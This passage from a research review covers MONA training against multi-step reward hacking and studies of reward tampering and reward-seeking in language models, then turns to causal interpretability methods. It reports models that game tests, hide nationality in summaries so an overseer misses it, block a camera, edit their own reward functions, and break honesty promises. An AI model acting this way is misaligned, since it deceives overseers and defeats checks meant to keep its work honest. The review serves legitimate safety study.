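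The MONA paper includes a causal influence diagram and a short proof based on the graphical test. Under ordinary training, an agent may have an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, its incentives are limited to the immediate result of its action and the reward and approval for that action. The training method does not use a causal model.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three settings:

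- **Writing code.** Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it typically wrote one trivial test ten times, followed by incorrect code that passed. With MONA it earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Judging loans.** The model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided using only the summary. The "correct" decisions always matched nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded this by hiding nationality in the summary's tone. MONA reached about 0.4.
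- **Blocking a camera.** In a gridworld, an agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. It can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original data that agents did this 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA.

To check that nationality caused the loan decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

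Two further experiments come closer to testing the causal explanation. In the first, training began with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA stopped it from doing so, which shows that MONA does more than prevent agents from discovering the trick. In the second, the overseer based its approval of a loan summary on the decision a separate, frozen model made after reading the summary. This restored a path from the summary through the decision to the reward, and the agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries.

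MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers, and it stops agents from learning good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Approval may also be hard to automate. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one, the best agent never blocked the camera but did the task correctly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. Heath's training runs were very short, so this result may reflect too little training.

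### Reward hacking in language models

Most other recent experiments show that reward tampering occurs but do not test the causal analysis. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In a new setting, the models then sometimes (less than 1% of the time) rewrote their own reward functions, and further training did not eliminate this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cautions that such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

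In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with opportunities to cheat, such as skipping checks or altering the functions that evaluate the work. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones. These rates may not carry over to other settings, because *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted exploits in 21 games, found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

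A more direct test would compare the same agent with and without the ability to change its reward program. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes suitable tasks, in which the agent can read and sometimes edit the program that scores its work. A separate evaluator checks the result on data the agent can't access.

The incentive analysis also assumes that an agent pursues reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far this is true of language models. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, giving the copies opposite accounts of what the model's grader, the automated process that scores it, rewards, and then compared how the copies behaved. This intervention on the model's beliefs can distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that does what its developers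 want, even if the two behave identically in training.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to break a promise to be honest in order to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average effect of the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

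Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more like the reward-seeking agent in the diagrams. But a model can do what it predicts its grader will reward without tampering with the grader. The experiment also did not test whether removing a causal path would prevent tampering.

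## What can causal interventions show about the inside of a trained model?

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and then observed its behaviour. Interpretability researchers intervene inside the network, on its activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. Each neuron holds one activation. The neurons form layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers.

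Pearl's methods are unusually easy to apply to trained networks. An epidemiologist has to make assumptions about the causal graph, but a trained network is a structural causal model whose functions are all known. The input normally determines every activation, but researchers can set any activation to any value and rerun the same input as often as they like. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) call networks "closed and controlled systems" for this reason.

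The hard part is choosing meaningful variables. Reading through millions of multiplications doesn't explain why a model refused a request, and a single neuron often helps to represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers have to find variables such as "this request is harmful" in the activations, then show that the network uses them.

### Finding the parts that carry an effect

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's direct and indirect effects to the components of the language model GPT-2 to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Their measure of bias divides the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it, which gives 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They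 define the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it has when the sentence says "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the natural indirect effect. The neuron corresponds to the aspirin in Pearl's drug example. To measure the natural direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

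Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 sentences. In GPT-2 Small, changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. The average total effect was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy of the model with random weights, so the bias came from training.

They also tested attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and changing ten of them matched the effect of changing them all.

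The heads acted mostly independently. When the researchers changed them one at a time and added up the effects, the sum was within about 11% of the effect of changing them together. For neurons in GPT-2 Small, the separate effects added up to 4, while changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112. Most of that effect comes from neurons acting together, so testing them one by one would miss nearly all of it.

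### Activation patching

Swapping activations between runs is now usually known as activation patching, though some researchers also use the term for other interventions, such as setting an activation to zero. A common test case is indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Researchers can score the model by how strongly it favours "Mary" over "John". With invented scores, a test of one attention head goes as follows:

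1. Run the model on this clean prompt and save the head's activations. The score is 3.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John". The score is −3.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's activations with the saved ones and let the later layers respond. The score is 1.5.
4. Calculate the share of the original behaviour that the patch recovered:

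recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75

The numerator of this fraction is the natural indirect effect, through the head, of changing the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and the denominator is the total effect of that change. Because components interact, the recoveries of different heads don't necessarily add up to 1.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how much of a behaviour in GPT-2 Small returned when different sets of attention heads were restored. On average, a set of three heads recovered 96.4% of the behaviour, a set of seven recovered 95.9% and a set of thirteen recovered 97.2%. Restoring any of these sets is therefore enough to bring back most of the behaviour on the tested prompts. But the scores are too similar to identify one set as the mechanism, and they do not show what the heads compute.

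### Testing an algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction is a way to test what the parts of a network compute. A researcher writes a simple algorithm as a causal model, pairs each of its variables with a location in the network, and checks whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding intervention in the network.

In an example from Geiger, Lu and colleagues, a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes a + b, stores the result at a certain location, and then adds c. The test uses a base input of 1, 2, 3 and a source input of 4, 5, 6. On the base input, the hypothesized algorithm outputs 6. If we replace its value of a + b with the value from the source input, 4 + 5 = 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

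The researcher then does the same to the network, by copying the activations at the suspected location from the source run into the base run. The output depends on what the location holds:

| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 12 |
| a alone | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 |

One correct result could be a coincidence, so researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. With single-digit numbers there are 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million pairs of base and source to test.

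Ordinary outputs can't show whether the network adds a and b first, because a network that adds b and c first gives the same sums. A probe, a small model that researchers train to read a variable from the activations, can't show this either, because it might find a + b at a location that later layers ignore. In that case, the swap would give 6, showing that the network doesn't use the value there.

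Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are logically related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Google's language model BERT, after further training on this task, got 88% of a difficult test set right, compared with 46% for an older type of network. Swaps showed that BERT partly followed an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results, while the older network did not.

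The theory has several sources besides Pearl. The philosopher James Woodward argued that a causal explanation answers questions about what would happen if things were different. In 2017 Rubenstein and colleagues defined when one causal model is a consistent transformation of another. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern then defined a stricter relation, in which each variable of the simple model corresponds to its own group of variables in the detailed one. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended this work and showed that many interpretability methods are special cases of the theory. Mediation analysis, for instance, tests an algorithm with only three variables, which form a chain from input to component to output.

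### Variables spread across neurons

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons store two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. Swapping one neuron's value changes part of each input. To swap a single input, a researcher has to rotate the activations back, exchange one coordinate and rotate the result forward again.

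In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. A method called distributed alignment search finds one by training the rotation until swaps in the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that is given two pairs of objects and must classify the pairs as alike if both match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but they found a suitable rotation.

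A rotation is a simple mapping between the network and the algorithm. More complex mappings could reveal variables that a rotation would miss, but they could also lead researchers to attribute variables to the network that it does not have.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the translation, some translation gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

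- The possible inputs form a list, as all finite pieces of text do.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network does the task correctly.

The addition example gives an idea of why this works. Suppose the network actually adds b and c first. Its activations still identify the input, so a flexible translation can map the state for 1, 2, 3 to the label "a + b = 3", although the network never computed that sum. When the researcher changes the label to 9, the translation must convert the result back into activations. It can use any activations that make the later layers output 12, so the network passes the test only because of the translation.

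Sutter and colleagues then showed that such translations can be learned in practice. They tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. The algorithm for the indirect object task first checks the order in which the names appear, then uses it to pick the answer. With a flexible translation, even models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task. The largest model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible translation scored almost perfectly throughout training.

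Researchers can avoid this result by using only linear translations, such as rotations. A rotation treats every input the same way, so it can't give each input its own convenient label. Whether it produces a match depends on how information is arranged in the network. In the largest Pythia model, linear translations reached near-perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

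This limit relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. If a network stores a variable in some other way, a linear search may miss it, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network does not use the algorithm. The limit is also an incomplete safeguard, because Sutter and colleagues found that linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the translations had themselves learned part of the task.

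### Replies to the objection

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues had already left linearity out of their theory because requiring it might exclude real structure. They treat the right kind of translation as an empirical question. The 2025 paper by Geiger, Harding and Icard comes closest to a reply. Under its definition, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations. Philosophers had met a similar problem when they tried to say which physical systems perform a computation, because the claim that a system does so becomes trivial if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed.

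There is fairly good evidence that language models represent variables linearly. Researchers have found linear representations of variables involved in arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall, among other things. In August 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear causal variable. But Csordás and colleagues found one in small networks they had trained to repeat sequences. The direction of the activations stored which symbol appeared, and their size stored its position.

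Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that questions about implementation are best studied through generalisation and prediction. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. A flexible translation trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set. But flexible translations did work on new sentences with familiar names, so test cases must differ from the training cases in a way that exposes memorisation. A high score is therefore weak evidence unless an untrained network scores low with the same kind of translation and the match also holds for substantially different inputs.

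The objection is much weaker against ordinary activation patching. When a researcher copies a head's activations unchanged, there is no learned translation that could do the task instead of the network.

Researchers often check their results during an experiment and stop when the numbers look good, which makes ordinary error margins unreliable. Asiaee proposes margins that remain valid however often someone checks. Asiaee's experiments also show how much a score depends on the choice of swaps. One test compared a network for recognising handwritten digits with a version that kept half the neurons in one layer. The two agreed 99% of the time when each of those neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

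These guarantees do not address the objection from Sutter and colleagues. If a random network scores 100% with a flexible translation, better statistics will only confirm the score. Asiaee acknowledges that the method can't establish whether the chosen algorithm captures the network's causal structure.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They use Pearl's three levels to sort the claims, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

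| Level | Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether the layer helps to cause refusal |
| Intervention | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new jailbreaks |
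| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Associations, the first level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, leave open the possibility that an earlier layer recognises the harmful request and causes the refusal by another route, while also leaving a trace in the layer under study. An intervention can rule this out. But to prevent new jailbreaks, a developer needs to know more than how the model responds to the tested prompts.

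Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. This seems to conflict with Vig and colleagues' point that researchers can run the same sentence under any intervention they like. The two claims are compatible if we distinguish activations from concepts. A researcher can find out what a model would have done with a different activation by changing it and rerunning the prompt. But finding out what the model would have done had it recognised the request as harmful also requires knowing which change in the activations corresponds to that recognition and nothing else.

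The same gap appears in other popular methods. Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The method shows only that these features are enough to reconstruct the activations, though researchers often treat them as the network's own concepts. Automated tools then describe each feature in words and test whether the description predicts when the feature is active. These tests provide evidence of association, and Heap and colleagues found that such descriptions can score well even for random structure. Searches for circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour, do use interventions, but finding one circuit does not rule out others.

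More data of the same kind may not help. If every positive review in a dataset is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, no analysis of those reviews can separate sentiment from topic. Researchers need examples in which one changes without the other. Similarly, if all the harmful prompts in a refusal experiment are blunt demands and all the harmless ones are polite questions, an intervention that appears to act on the model's recognition of harm may be acting on its response to tone.
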